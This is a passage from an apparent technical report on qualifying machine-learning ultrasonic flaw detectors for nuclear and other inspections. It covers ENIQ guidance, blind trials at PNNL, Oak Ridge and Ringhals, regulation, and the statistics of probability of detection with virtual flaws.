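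An inspection procedure that passes qualification receives a certificate with no expiry date, but the plant owner must submit any technical change to the qualification body. Certificates for people should expire after an agreed period. If an inspection meets only part of its specification, for example because it finds flaws but doesn't measure them accurately enough, the parties can revise the specification or record the limitation on the certificate. Where the law requires qualification, only the national regulator can give permission to use the inspection, so a certificate is not enough.

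### Why a second reader needs qualification too

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), or Recommended Practice 13, applies this method to detectors and distinguishes four ways of using them.

| Role of the detector | What the analyst reads | What the qualification must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | All the data, without the detector's help | The detector's results, since they may sway the analyst |
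| Alert | All the data, with suspicious areas marked | The detector's results, for the same reason |
| Screening | Only the areas that the detector marks | Finding and locating flaws, plus identifying and measuring them if the detector does so |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | Finding, locating, identifying and measuring flaws |

The case for qualifying a detector is clearest when it screens the data, marking the areas an analyst will read, as EPRI's reactor lid detector does. An analyst who reads 2% of the data cannot catch a flaw in the other 98%, so ENIQ regards the detector as responsible for the areas it leaves unmarked.

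ENIQ concludes that a detector needs qualification however a plant uses it, even as a second reader of data that a qualified analyst has already read. It rejects the argument that a poor detector can do no harm in that role, because the detector's results can influence the analyst and the two readings may not stay independent. ENIQ mentions that a second reader can expose the analyst's false calls, but the same process could lead an analyst to withdraw a correct report of a faint crack because the detector found nothing there. Analysts might also read less carefully if they know that software will check their work. A plant could avoid the first danger by letting the detector add reports but never remove them, but the second would remain. ENIQ makes no exception for such an arrangement.

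### Freezing the model and separating the data

ENIQ requires the developer to stop the model's learning before the qualification trial. If the model kept changing in use, "qualification would be impossible", an EPRI engineer told EPRI Journal. The developer can train a second copy on new inspection data while the frozen one stays in service, but inspectors may not use the copy's results until it has passed its own qualification and replaced the earlier version. ENIQ's guidance does not cover models that continue learning during inspections.

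ENIQ expects a frozen model's performance to "carry on unaltered" from the trial to the real inspection, but freezing the model cannot guarantee this. A worn probe or an unfamiliar weld produces different data, and performance may then fall even though the model has not changed. The technical justification therefore has to show that the trial data resemble the data the detector will receive at the plant.

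The guidance divides the data into three sets. Developers fit the model to the training data and use the test data to follow its progress and compare versions. The qualification body designs and holds the qualification data, which nobody may use for any other purpose. The separation matters because each time developers choose between versions by their test results, they favour whichever version happens to suit the flaws in that data. After many such choices, the test score overstates how well the detector will do on new flaws. The same problem could affect the qualification data if a developer failed the trial, learned which flaws the detector had missed, and tried again on the same set. The 2026 methodology guards against this in ordinary blind trials by forbidding the qualification body to reveal details of flaws it intends to reuse.

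In the technical justification, the developer must also describe the training data, including any simulated or altered flaws, and show that the data cover the whole detection target, include representative examples of both flaws and sound material, and contain no bias that would harm the results. ENIQ sets no minimum number of training examples but suggests showing how performance improves as the developer adds data. A levelling-off suggests that the model has learned most of what it can from such data. Developers can also train several versions on different parts of the data and compare them to show how far the results depend on the particular examples chosen.

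ENIQ is less strict about how developers report the results. It accepts a hit/miss POD curve, an ROC curve or another suitable measure, and says a detection threshold does not carry over straightforwardly to machine learning. Kompanets and colleagues avoided that difficulty by fixing their bridge detector's threshold first. A qualification body that wants to know which sizes of flaw a detector misses would do better to insist on POD.

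### One blind trial with harder flaws

In an ordinary European qualification, the inspection team first demonstrates the procedure in an open trial, in which it knows where the flaws are and explains its results to the qualification body. The analysts then take a blind trial. ENIQ recommends merging the two trials for a machine learning detector, because the analyst has a smaller role and there is less reason to test the procedure and its operator separately. The single trial must be blind, so that its results are independent of the data used in development and in the technical justification. It should still include flaws that test the limits of the procedure, some of them smaller than the detection target. The detector does not have to find these smaller flaws, but they show how much margin it has.

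ENIQ's example of a pass criterion is that the detector find 100% of the flaws at or above the detection target. How strict this is compared with ASME's eight out of ten depends on the number of flaws in the trial, which ENIQ does not specify. Finding ten flaws out of ten shows a POD of at least 74% with 95% confidence, while showing at least 90% takes 29 out of 29. Using worst-case flaws partly compensates for a small trial, because finding ten difficult cracks is stronger evidence than finding ten ordinary ones.

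Machine learning weakens that argument. The flaws hardest for an ultrasonic probe to detect are those that return the least sound, but a machine learning detector can also miss a flaw with a strong, clear echo if few of its training examples looked like it. ENIQ therefore says that flaw types that were scarce in the training data may count as worst-case flaws for a detector. To choose them, the qualification body needs an accurate account of the training data, so the developer's description of the data matters to the trial as well as to the written case. The qualification body also needs specimens or recordings of the scarce types, and the developer probably had few of those because they are hard to obtain.

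ENIQ allows a qualification body to rely on earlier evidence instead of a trial when the detector has already worked in a similar setting and the developer can show that the data reaching it have not changed. The same option exists for conventional inspections. For a detector, the decision depends on what counts as similar, and the contrast between Elen and colleagues' two pipe sections is a reason for caution.

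### What the 2026 methodology changes

The fifth issue of ENIQ's general methodology, published in April 2026, changes very little for machine learning. It reorganises several sections and adds a diagram of the process and a section on how to assemble a qualification body. It also adds Recommended Practice 13, the guidance on machine learning detectors, to the list of supporting documents. That guidance is still in its first issue, from 2021.

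The two documents also disagree in places. The 2026 methodology still recommends qualifying the procedure separately from the people who use it, and prefers open trials for the procedure, whereas the 2021 machine learning guidance recommends one blind trial for both. The methodology also calls for every decision step in interpreting the results to be written down clearly enough to trace, and classes a procedure as unsuitable for qualification if those steps are missing. Nobody can write down a neural network's steps that way. The 2021 guidance does not require developers to justify every parameter, and it treats a frozen model like any other inspection software. A qualification body can reasonably follow the more specific document, but ENIQ has not explained how to reconcile the two, and national organisations can decide how to use its recommended practices. The Ringhals qualification shows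 that the approach can work in practice.

### The NRC and EPRI

The United States does not yet have a counterpart to ENIQ's guidance on machine learning. NRC staff and the nuclear industry held their annual exchange on inspection technology on January 21 and 22, 2026. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists presentations on human factors, commercial software for assisted analysis and the development of an AI qualification protocol, as well as a 20-minute presentation of the NRC staff's perspective on using machine learning in inspections. EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* had reported a year earlier that EPRI was working on such a protocol. None of these presentations created a requirement, so Appendix VIII remains the binding test for ultrasonic inspections of the components it covers.

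An NRC working group has also looked at guidance for AI across the agency's work. It discussed nine options and judged four the least suitable, given how AI is used in the nuclear industry today. The choices NRC describes range from a desk guide for its staff to a formal regulatory guide, which would take more effort and might need outside help.

An American protocol would have to specify whether the pass mark applies to the detector alone or to the detector and analyst together. Testing them together is closer to how plants would use the system, but a good analyst could then compensate for a weak detector, or the reverse. The protocol would also have to limit how much retraining of the kind EPRI did in its US trial a developer may do before the detector needs a new test. Advanced reactors will raise similar questions, because heat and limited access may rule out the usual inspection methods.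 EPRI (2026) expects the replacement monitoring and inspection techniques to go through qualification and a performance demonstration before use.

### Guidance for ships, factories and wind turbines

Outside nuclear power, most guidance on detectors describes good practice without requiring a measured detection rate. The *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* from Lloyd's Register, which sets technical rules for ships, gives advisory recommendations on developing, validating, deploying and governing detectors. DNV's 2023 recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems calls for developers to make explicit claims about a system and support each claim with evidence. A developer could claim a particular probability of detection (POD), but the practice does not specify what it should be.

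ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that helps a person read digital X-ray images. An ASTM guide offers information and options but does not prescribe a course of action. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) says it has written several drafts of a standard on using machine learning in inspection and took public comments on the latest until October 19, 2026.

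These bodies differ from ENIQ over who is responsible for a miss. Lloyd's Register leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and their organisations. In screening, that would make analysts answerable for data they never saw. Kinsey, in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm*, asks whether the blame for a wrong result should fall on the software's developer, the equipment supplier, the technician or the body that certified the technician. He expects the courts to decide if the industry does not. He runs ASNT's certification business, which will keep certifying people and leave the validation of algorithms to standards bodies and developers. Existing exams test whether a technician can read the data, and Kinsey points out that supervising a detector also requires knowing when to distrust it.

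Wind turbine blades have even fewer rules. EPRI's *A White Paper on Wind Turbine Blade Defect and Damage Categorization* reports that the industry has not agreed on standard maintenance practices and that no regulations impose any. But companies already use detectors to analyze drone photographs of blades. DNV's *Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)* announces a joint project with the industry to work out how a third party could validate these detectors, including which performance measures to use.

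### Bridge rules in the United States and Japan

US federal standards normally require a bridge inspection at least every two years, and inspectors must examine fracture-critical steel members from within arm's length. Team leaders must complete an approved course and score at least 70% in its final assessment. The standards do not require anyone to show what share of real cracks they find, and they set no detection rate for software. Arkansas could therefore comply with them while its inspectors missed the I-40 fracture for years.

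Japan publishes measurements of how well inspection technologies perform but sets no pass mark. Its bridges need a close visual inspection every five years, and since 2019 the national guidelines have allowed other methods if the responsible engineer judges that they give equivalent results. To help engineers decide, the infrastructure ministry publishes a catalogue of inspection technologies, including drones, cameras and software that marks cracks in photographs. Each entry gives performance figures in a common format and the test conditions, so engineers can compare products on evidence. US bridge owners have no such national catalogue. Engineers in Japan must still decide whether a product is good enough and whether the bridge they are inspecting resembles the one in the test.

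### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is legally binding and applies across sectors. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A detector that checks a gas main or a power station could qualify, because the Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A detector that looks for cracks in a road bridge is a less certain case, because the Act refers to the management and operation of road traffic but does not mention road structures.

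Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions. The Act gives no figures for the thresholds or the accuracy. A developer who chose a POD of 70%, tested for it and declared it would still have to persuade the authorities that 70% was appropriate for a gas main, and the Act gives no method for deciding whether it is.

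The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that improve the result of a completed human activity or perform a preparatory task for an assessment. The developer of a second reader could try to argue that it improves completed human work, and the developer of a screening detector that it performs a preparatory task. The argument for screening looks weak, because a detector that decides which 2% of the data a person sees strongly influences the outcome. ENIQ would require qualification in both cases.

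The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were behind schedule.

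## Blind trials on specimens with known flaws

The tester knows where every flaw in a specimen is, so they can record a miss even when a detector and an analyst both overlook the same flaw. EPRI could not do this in its comparison on a working reactor. The tester can also choose the size and position of the flaws, so they can concentrate on the difficult ones.

### A commercial detector on dissimilar metal welds

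In 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested Box, a commercial detector made by the Finnish company Trueflaw, for the NRC. Trueflaw also developed the Ringhals detector with EPRI. Elen and colleagues ran Box on ultrasonic data from welds between two different metals, such as those that join a steel nozzle to a stainless steel pipe. In *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, Trueflaw's chief executive, Virkkunen (2025), calls these welds notoriously difficult to inspect. He lists the company's 2022 results on qualification data for them as "OK", but PNNL's test had the advantage of being run outside the company.

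Most of the specimens were pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches across, and one was 36 inches across. Two had a thick layer of extra weld metal on the outside, as a repaired pipe might. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, made by repeated heating and cooling, and a few were notches cut with electric sparks. The team scanned each weld from both sides, using the same procedure that had produced Box's training data. The team left out scans of cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed for them.

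A senior ultrasonic inspector then compared each of Box's marks with the known flaws. The first correct mark on a flaw counted as a detection. Further marks on the same flaw, and marks with no size, counted as neither detections nor false calls. In one example, Box made six marks for two flaws, and the inspector recorded two detections and discarded the other four marks. An analyst at a plant would have had to look at all six. Box's position data were too limited for PNNL to set a maximum distance between a mark and a flaw, so each match depended on the judgement of an inspector who knew where the flaws were.

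The version of Box that PNNL received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision, the share of counted marks that were real flaws, was 0.44, so it also made about 47 false calls (37/84 ≈ 0.44).

Elen and colleagues also report a false-call probability of 44%, but they don't say what they divided by. It cannot be the share of counted marks that were false, because that was 47/84, or 56%. If it is the share of sound lengths of weld that Box marked, it is more than twice the 20% that ASME allows a candidate in a test with 20 flaws. An analyst could reject many of the marks before reporting, so Box and the analyst together might still pass.

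A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen and colleagues received it in June 2025, or in July according to Elen's later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. Neither account gives the number of false calls, which matters because a detector that marks more places will hit more flaws by chance.

### What 37 out of 40 and 40 out of 40 prove

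Elen and colleagues give 95% bounds of 81.46% and 99.19% for the April version's detection rate. The standard exact calculation for 37 successes in 40 gives 79.6% and 98.4%, so they probably used another method. Either way, the true rate could be well below 90%.

The 90/95 rule needs only a lower bound. To find it, the tester looks for the POD at which a detector would miss three or fewer of 40 flaws just 5% of the time. With p as the POD, the equation is

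p^40 + 40(1−p)p^39 + 780(1−p)²p^38 + 9,880(1−p)³p^37 = 0.05

As in the 29-of-29 test, the equation has one term for each number of misses, here from zero to three, and its solution is p = 0.817. The April version has therefore shown a POD of about 82% with 95% confidence, which is below the required 90%. A detector with a POD of exactly 90% would miss three or fewer flaws in 42% of such trials. Box would have needed 76 flaws to meet the 90/95 rule with three misses.

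For the newer version, only the first term remains. Setting p^40 = 0.05 gives p = 0.928, so 40 hits out of 40 would show a POD of at least about 93% with 95% confidence, which meets the rule. But this calculation assumes a fresh trial with 40 independent results, and there are several reasons to doubt that PNNL had one.

PNNL ran both versions on the same data. Elen and colleagues do not say whether Trueflaw learned which flaws the April version had missed. If it did, the second test was no longer blind. They also do not say whether a flaw scanned from both sides of the weld counted once or twice. If the 40 results came from 20 flaws, a perfect score would show a POD of only 86%.

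Flaws in the same specimen also share a weld, a surface and a manufacturer, so a detector that finds one may be more likely to find the rest. Suppose 40 flaws lay in ten specimens, four in each, and the detector always found either all the flaws in a specimen or none. The trial would then contain only ten independent results, and ten successes out of ten demonstrate a POD of at least 74%. For the newer version of Box, the minimum POD demonstrated is probably between 74% and 93%, depending on how alike the flaws in each specimen were.

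Even a trial with 40 independent flaws would not give a90/95 if their sizes varied, because the detection rate would apply only to that mixture of sizes. Suppose two detectors each find 37 of 40 flaws, ten small and 30 large, but one misses three small flaws and the other misses three large ones. Both have a 92.5% detection rate, but an owner whose detection target lies between the two sizes could accept the first detector and should worry about the second. PNNL has not published the sizes of the three flaws that Box missed. The newer version's results can't be used to fit a POD curve, because the hit/miss model needs some misses. Elen lists POD curves among the next steps, and NRC scheduled another presentation on commercial detectors for January 2026.

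Czeszumska's *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (2025), a presentation for EPRI, describes a proposed American test that starts with a frozen model and recorded data. The detector must mark every flawed region before a candidate sees the data. This requirement resembles ASME's rule that a procedure must be able to detect every flaw within its scope. The candidate then reviews the marks and has to meet the usual limits on misses and false calls. The April version of Box would fail on its three misses alone, but the newer version would have passed the first stage.

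### Changing the specimen and the settings at Oak Ridge

PNNL scanned its specimens under the conditions Box was trained for. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also working for the NRC, deliberately changed the conditions between training and testing. In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) trained a small neural network to label ultrasonic images as flawed or sound. Each image is a slice through the metal, so a long crack appears in many images.

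They used four stainless steel specimens. Two were welded plates, about 73 and 29 mm thick, each with four saw cuts about 100 mm long. The third was part of a 14-inch pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks, and the fourth was a 24-inch pipe with three such cracks and four saw cuts. The table shows the results of training the network on one set of flaws and testing it on another.

| Training flaws | Test specimen | Flawed images found | Sound images wrongly marked |
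|---|---|---|---|
| Saw cuts, thick plate | Thin plate | 83% | 5% |
| Saw cuts, thick plate | 24-inch pipe | 89% | 14% |
| Saw cuts, thick plate | 14-inch pipe | 31% | 8% |
| Saw cuts, both plates | 14-inch pipe | 95% | 50% |
| Cracks, 14-inch pipe | Thin plate | 100% | 99% |
| Cracks, 14-inch pipe | 24-inch pipe | 0% | 0% |
| Cracks, 24-inch pipe | 14-inch pipe | 0% | 0% |
| Cracks, 24-inch pipe | Saw cuts in the same pipe | 92% | 11% |

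The network trained on saw cuts in the thick plate did well on the cracks in the 24-inch pipe, so training on simple saw cuts can help a network recognise real cracks. It did badly on the 14-inch pipe, where the sound had to cross the weld to reach cracks on the far side. Sun and colleagues also suggest that these cracks were relatively small, but the results for individual cracks do not fit that explanation well. The network did worst on the largest crack, which was 70 mm long and went through two thirds of the wall, recognising only 16% of its images. It recognised 54% of the images of the smallest, which was 13.5 mm long and went through an eighth of the wall. These results conflict with the assumption behind a POD curve that larger flaws are easier to find.

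Training on real cracks did not help by itself. The network that learned from the 14-inch pipe marked almost everything in the thin plate and nothing in the 24-inch pipe. Sun and colleagues could not tell whether the cracks in the two pipes differed too much or the network had memorised its few examples. When they retrained the network on the saw cuts from the 24-inch pipe, it found 83% of the flawed images in the thin plate and wrongly marked 22% of the sound ones. They warn that a qualified detector would probably need to be requalified after such retraining.

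The last two rows of the table show how easily a developer can get a flattering result. The same network found 92% of the flawed images when the test flaws came from the pipe it had trained on, and none when they came from another pipe. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each specimen entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

They also changed how the test data were collected and prepared. For training, they had adjusted all the images to the same gain (signal amplification), cropped out surface echoes and repeated reflections, and used a probe that sends shear waves, which vibrate the metal at right angles to their direction of travel. The next table gives the share of flawed images found by the network trained on the thick plate when one of these conditions changed.

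| Test data | Thin plate | 14-inch pipe | 24-inch pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preparation and probe | 83% | 31% | 89% |
| No gain adjustment | 28% | 15% | 94% |
| No cropping | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Longitudinal-wave probe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the probe angle had similar effects. A network trained on data collected at 45 degrees found no flaws at 60 or 70 degrees, even in the plate it had trained on. Freezing the model alone would not have prevented any of these failures, so an owner has to qualify the cropping and gain steps together with the model.

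A human inspector would notice the change from shear to longitudinal waves at once, because the images look different, but the network gave no warning. Sun and colleagues point out that it returns an answer for any input, and that in a plant there is no list of true flaws to check that answer against. They recommend methods that also estimate how confident the network should be, though they describe these as still a research topic.

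### Why finding nothing scored 73%

The network that Elen and colleagues trained on the thick plate found none of the flaws in the 14-inch pipe, but its accuracy was 73% because 352 of the 480 images were sound. It would have scored 50% if half the images had been sound, and 99% if 99 out of every 100 had been.

Sun and colleagues' earlier network found 31% of the flawed images from the same pair of specimens, but its accuracy was 76%, only three percentage points higher than that of Elen and colleagues' version, which found none. Elen and colleagues do not explain why their version missed every flaw. Sun and colleagues had produced the same result, with no flaws found and 73% accuracy, just by leaving the test images uncropped.

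Accuracy was even more misleading on welds between different metals. On one specimen, the network trained on the thick stainless steel plate scored 85% but found only 7% of the flawed images. A network that marked no images as flawed would have scored 89%, because 712 of the 804 images were sound.

None of these image rates is a POD. The 14-inch pipe provided 480 images but only three cracks. The 2023 network marked at least some images of each crack, so an analyst who checked the marks might have found all three. The 2025 network would have given the analyst no reason to look at any of them. Even finding all three cracks would show only that the POD is at least 37%, with 95% confidence.

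### Other models and altered training images

Elen and colleagues' network that made no false calls on the 24-inch pipe was an ordinary classifier, which learned from labelled examples. The network that missed only one flawed image but wrongly marked more than half the sound ones was an anomaly detector, which learns what sound metal looks like and marks whatever differs from it. Anomaly detectors are attractive where flaws are scarce, but they can also mark harmless changes in the weld.

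Elen and colleagues' third method needed no labels. It reduced each image to a few numbers and sorted the images into groups, which matched the flawed and sound images perfectly. This result is less impressive because the method only had to separate images within one specimen that contained plenty of both kinds. A reactor lid may contain no flaws, and a method that always forms two groups would still split the images of sound metal into two groups.

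The Oak Ridge team tried to make the anomaly detector more tolerant by giving it altered copies of its training images. *Anomaly Detection of Weld Flaws Using Ultrasonic B-scan Images and Autoencoder*, by Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, describes small changes to position, size and signal strength. Elen and colleagues measured the effect by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random flawed image scores higher than a random sound one. The area appears to have risen from a range of about 0.6–0.98 across tests to 0.97–0.999. This is a large improvement in ranking, but it does not show how many flaws the detector would miss at the threshold chosen for an inspection.

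How a developer represents the data may matter as much as the type of model. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, summarised how the echo changes as the probe moves past a flaw and let software choose among several models. They report good results on three specimens that were not used in training. The failures at Oak Ridge are therefore not inevitable, but a developer can only tell whether a detector avoids them by testing it on new specimens.

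### The Ringhals qualification

Swedish law requires owners to inspect reactor vessels with qualified systems, and an independent body must assess each qualification. The Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021) explains that owners usually set the detection target by calculating the largest flaw with which the part would still be safe, then subtracting the growth expected before the next inspection. They often subtract the possible error in measuring the flaw as well. For example, if the part would still be safe with a crack 10 mm deep, the expected growth were 3 mm and the possible measurement error were 1 mm, the detection target would be 6 mm.

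The independent body at Ringhals was the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC). Its general rules, in Hjern's *Qualification Process* (2022), normally call for at least ten flaws. A procedure must detect every flaw at or above the detection target and report its position to within 10 mm. Analysts work on blind specimens and must find at least 80% of the flaws, or all of them if there are fewer than ten. They may not miss any crack at or above the acceptable depth. False calls may not exceed 20% of the number of flaws, so an analyst tested on ten flaws may make at most two.

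According to Virkkunen, Trueflaw built the detector in 2020, and in 2021 the detector found every flaw in a set of qualification data. US field trials followed in 2022 and 2023. Ringhals had no specimens of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and SQC examined and approved them. EPRI Journal describes an open test followed by a blind one.

Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, wanted the detector to screen all the data before any analyst saw it. Leif Esp, who managed the work for EPRI, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". In the blind test, the detector had to mark every known flaw before the analysts could begin. It did, and the analysts then received the marked areas and access to the rest of the data. Every analyst who took the test passed.

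SQC may have used more than its usual minimum of ten flaws, but EPRI Journal does not give the number. With ten flaws, the detector's perfect score would show a probability of detection of at least 74% with 95% confidence. The specimens probably included difficult flaws, which ENIQ recommends to make the result more convincing. EPRI Journal also does not report the number of analysts, their individual scores or their false calls. Without a comparison group that worked unaided, the pass rate cannot show how much the detector helped the analysts.

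The test also did not measure how often analysts would catch a flaw that the detector missed, because they began only after the detector had found every flaw. They could have looked outside the marked areas, but they never needed to. A plant that uses a detector as its first screen particularly needs to know this rate.

It is also unclear whether the detector had been trained on any of the test specimens. EPRI's training data included practice specimens, and EPRI also supplied the specimens for the test. SQC was responsible for keeping the blind test independent, but neither EPRI Journal nor Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) explains how SQC checked for overlap.

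### Two outages at Ringhals

Vattenfall used the detector during two consecutive maintenance outages. In the first, analysts initially did not trust it and read all the data themselves, but within several days they were confident it was not missing anything. In the second, Vattenfall relied on it from the start. EPRI Journal reports that the inspection took less time but does not say by how much.

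The analysts' full review was a sensible precaution, but its value as evidence depends on how many flaws the reactor lids contained. If they contained none, the detector could not have missed one, and several days of agreement would show only that the analysts and the detector both classified sound metal correctly. EPRI Journal does not report whether the inspections found any flaws.

It also does not report what share of the Ringhals data the detector marked. The 3% average in the same article comes from earlier field trials.

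The main public accounts come from EPRI and Trueflaw, which developed the system. ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* closely follows Trueflaw's press release and adds no separate check. The Swedish nuclear power companies' rules require SQC to keep specimens, qualification documents and results confidential. Secrecy keeps blind specimens usable for later tests, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating what the Ringhals trial proved. SQC could publish the number of flaws, their size range and the number of false calls without revealing where any flaw lies.

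### What specimen trials leave out

Cost keeps the number of flaws small. PNNL and Oak Ridge used eight specimens containing 34 flaws in their experiments. The researchers scanned the specimens with several probes and at several angles, which produced thousands of images, but these still covered only 34 flaws. A laboratory would need 87 flaws to show a 90% probability of detection (POD) at each of three flaw sizes by the 29-of-29 test.

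Manufactured flaws also differ from those that form in service. A saw cut is a straight, open slot that reflects sound cleanly. A service crack can be narrow and branched, and some of the sound passes through where its faces touch. Manufactured thermal fatigue cracks are more realistic than saw cuts, but many cracks in reactor welds come from stress corrosion, which is caused by stress and the surrounding water acting together. A laboratory that has measured POD precisely for one kind of crack may therefore still know little about the POD for another.

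Technicians in a laboratory can take their time, clean the surface and repeat a poor scan, but in a plant they may have to use a remote probe on an uneven weld and keep to an outage schedule. A trial would reveal a weakness like the Oak Ridge network's sensitivity to gain only if the tester varied the gain.

Specimens also contain far more flaws than real structures. About 40% of the images in Sun and colleagues' main data set showed a flaw, while flaws are extremely rare in the data from a reactor lid. A frozen model that scores each image separately will give an image the same score regardless of how many other images show flaws. But human analysts may search more carefully during a test, when they expect to find flaws, than after days of seeing only sound metal.

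## Simulated and virtually implanted flaws

Developers who are short of flawed specimens can add flaws to digital inspection data instead of making them in metal. They can copy the recorded signal of a real flaw into data from flaw-free material, calculate a signal from the physics of the inspection, or train a neural network to generate one. Each method costs far less than making real flaws, but an added flaw may provide much less evidence than a real one.

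### Moving a recorded flaw

To make a virtual flaw from a recording, technicians scan a specimen with a known crack. Software subtracts data for an undamaged area from data for the cracked area and treats the difference as the crack's signal. It can then add that signal to data from another undamaged area, even in a different specimen. In a simplified example, the reading is 40 over the crack and 12 over undamaged metal. The crack accounts for 28, so adding it at a place that reads 15 gives 43. Adding half of it gives 29, which imitates a smaller crack. The software repeats this for every point in the echo, so the copied signal keeps its shape but appears against different background noise.

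The best-known early test of the method is the ultrasonic study by Virkkunen and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021. Their specimen was a stainless steel pipe weld with three thermal fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. They used a single scan line, taken at the probe angle that showed the cracks best, to make 20,000 images for training and checking a neural network. They weakened the echoes to represent smaller cracks, assuming that echo strength matters most for detection. They also copied patches of the scan showing crack-free metal to new places, to keep the network from learning to recognise traces of the copying instead of the cracks.

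The network and three experienced inspectors then examined 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. The network found every crack and made no false calls, and the study describes its performance as superhuman. The reported 90% detection sizes were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm for the inspectors and 0.9 mm for the network.

Virkkunen and colleagues reported the smallest crack the network found instead of a true a90/95, because the network had no misses to fit a curve to. To draw a curve, they added 30 invented misses on cracks of zero size to everyone's results. Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, explain that such misses generally make the curve steeper and its confidence bounds narrower, and that the analyst's choice of how many to add is a source of ambiguity.

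The network had also trained on thousands of versions of the three cracks used in the test. The inspectors could practise on similar images, but the result is still weak evidence of how they or the network would do on a fourth crack. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks cannot capture natural variation. Virkkunen and Koskinen (2019), in *Flaw Detection in Ultrasonic Data Using Deep Learning*, warn against using the trained network as it stands for real inspections.

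### Two virtual round robins

In a round robin, several teams inspect the same material so the organisers can compare their results. Sending data files instead of heavy specimens makes this much easier. For Virkkunen, Koskinen and Jessen-Juhler's *Virtual round robin*, 12 teams read files containing 66 virtual flaws, which the organisers had made from six flaws in a weld specimen and some small cracks in separate plates. The teams' a90/95 values ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 mm. Every team reported flaws in the one file that contained none.

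Meyer and Holmes judged the combined POD unrealistic because it was much better than teams had achieved on physical specimens of similar welds. They suggest the source recordings were too good. The technicians had known where the flaws were and had chosen the scan settings to suit them. Meyer and Holmes recommend recording source flaws at the quality expected in the inspection itself and including some that are hard to detect.

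*Virtual round robin 2* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama, 2023) describes the second exercise, which used ten source flaws and fuller data. Five teams returned results. Each found between 16 and 52 of the 65 flaws and made 3 to 18 false calls. A detector built by EPRI and Trueflaw found 64 flaws and made 23 false calls.

Some of those virtual flaws came from the same physical flaws that EPRI and Trueflaw had used to develop the detector. Virkkunen and colleagues expect this made little difference, because the two sets of recordings were made with different equipment settings and looked quite different. That is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. Before finalizing the set, they also tried the files on one of their own inspectors, who found 23 of 62 flaws, and then removed or replaced some of the missed flaws as too difficult. The final set therefore under-represents the flaws most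 likely to be missed.

The second exercise also casts doubt on weakening an echo to imitate a smaller crack. Neither flaw size nor echo strength clearly predicted which flaws the teams found. Local noise and the angles at which a flaw was visible seem to have mattered more. The weakened echo of an 8 mm crack may therefore be a poor substitute for the echo of a real 2 mm crack, and a POD curve based on that substitution may be wrong.

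### Why 10,000 copies are not 10,000 flaws

Suppose a developer makes a total of 10,000 copies of three cracks and the detector finds them all. If each copy were an independent flaw, the 29-of-29 calculation would give a POD of at least 0.05^(1/10,000), or 99.97%, with 95% confidence. If the detector gave the same answer for every copy of a crack, the trial would contain only three independent results, and the same calculation would give a POD of at least 0.05^(1/3), or 37%.

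Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Let k be the number of source cracks and m the number of copies of each. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two copies of the same crack, which is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different cracks and 1 if they always agree. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent flaws that would estimate the average detection rate equally well:

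n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, n_eff approaches k/ρ and then stops rising. The table applies the formula to 10,000 virtual flaws.

| Correlation between copies, ρ | Effective number of flaws from 3 cracks | Effective number of flaws from 30 cracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 291 | 2,313 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 292 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 60 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 |

With three cracks and a correlation of 0.25 between copies of the same crack, the first 300 copies provide as much information as 11.7 independent flaws, and the next 9,700 add the equivalent of only 0.3 more. The copies give a precise estimate of how often the detector finds these three cracks against various backgrounds, but no information about how much other cracks differ from these three.

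The developer does not know ρ in advance, and three cracks are too few to estimate it well, but ρ is unlikely to be close to zero. Virkkunen and colleagues noticed that one of their three cracks was difficult for both the inspectors and the network, and its size did not explain the difficulty. In the second round robin, 64 hits out of 65 would show a POD of at least 93% if the flaws were independent. If ρ were 0.5, those 65 flaws from about ten sources would be equivalent to only about 17 independent flaws, too few to meet the 90/95 rule even without a miss.

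The formula also treats the source cracks as a random sample of the cracks that occur in service. Copying thermal fatigue cracks, no matter how many times, provides no evidence about stress corrosion cracks.

### Calculating the signal from physics

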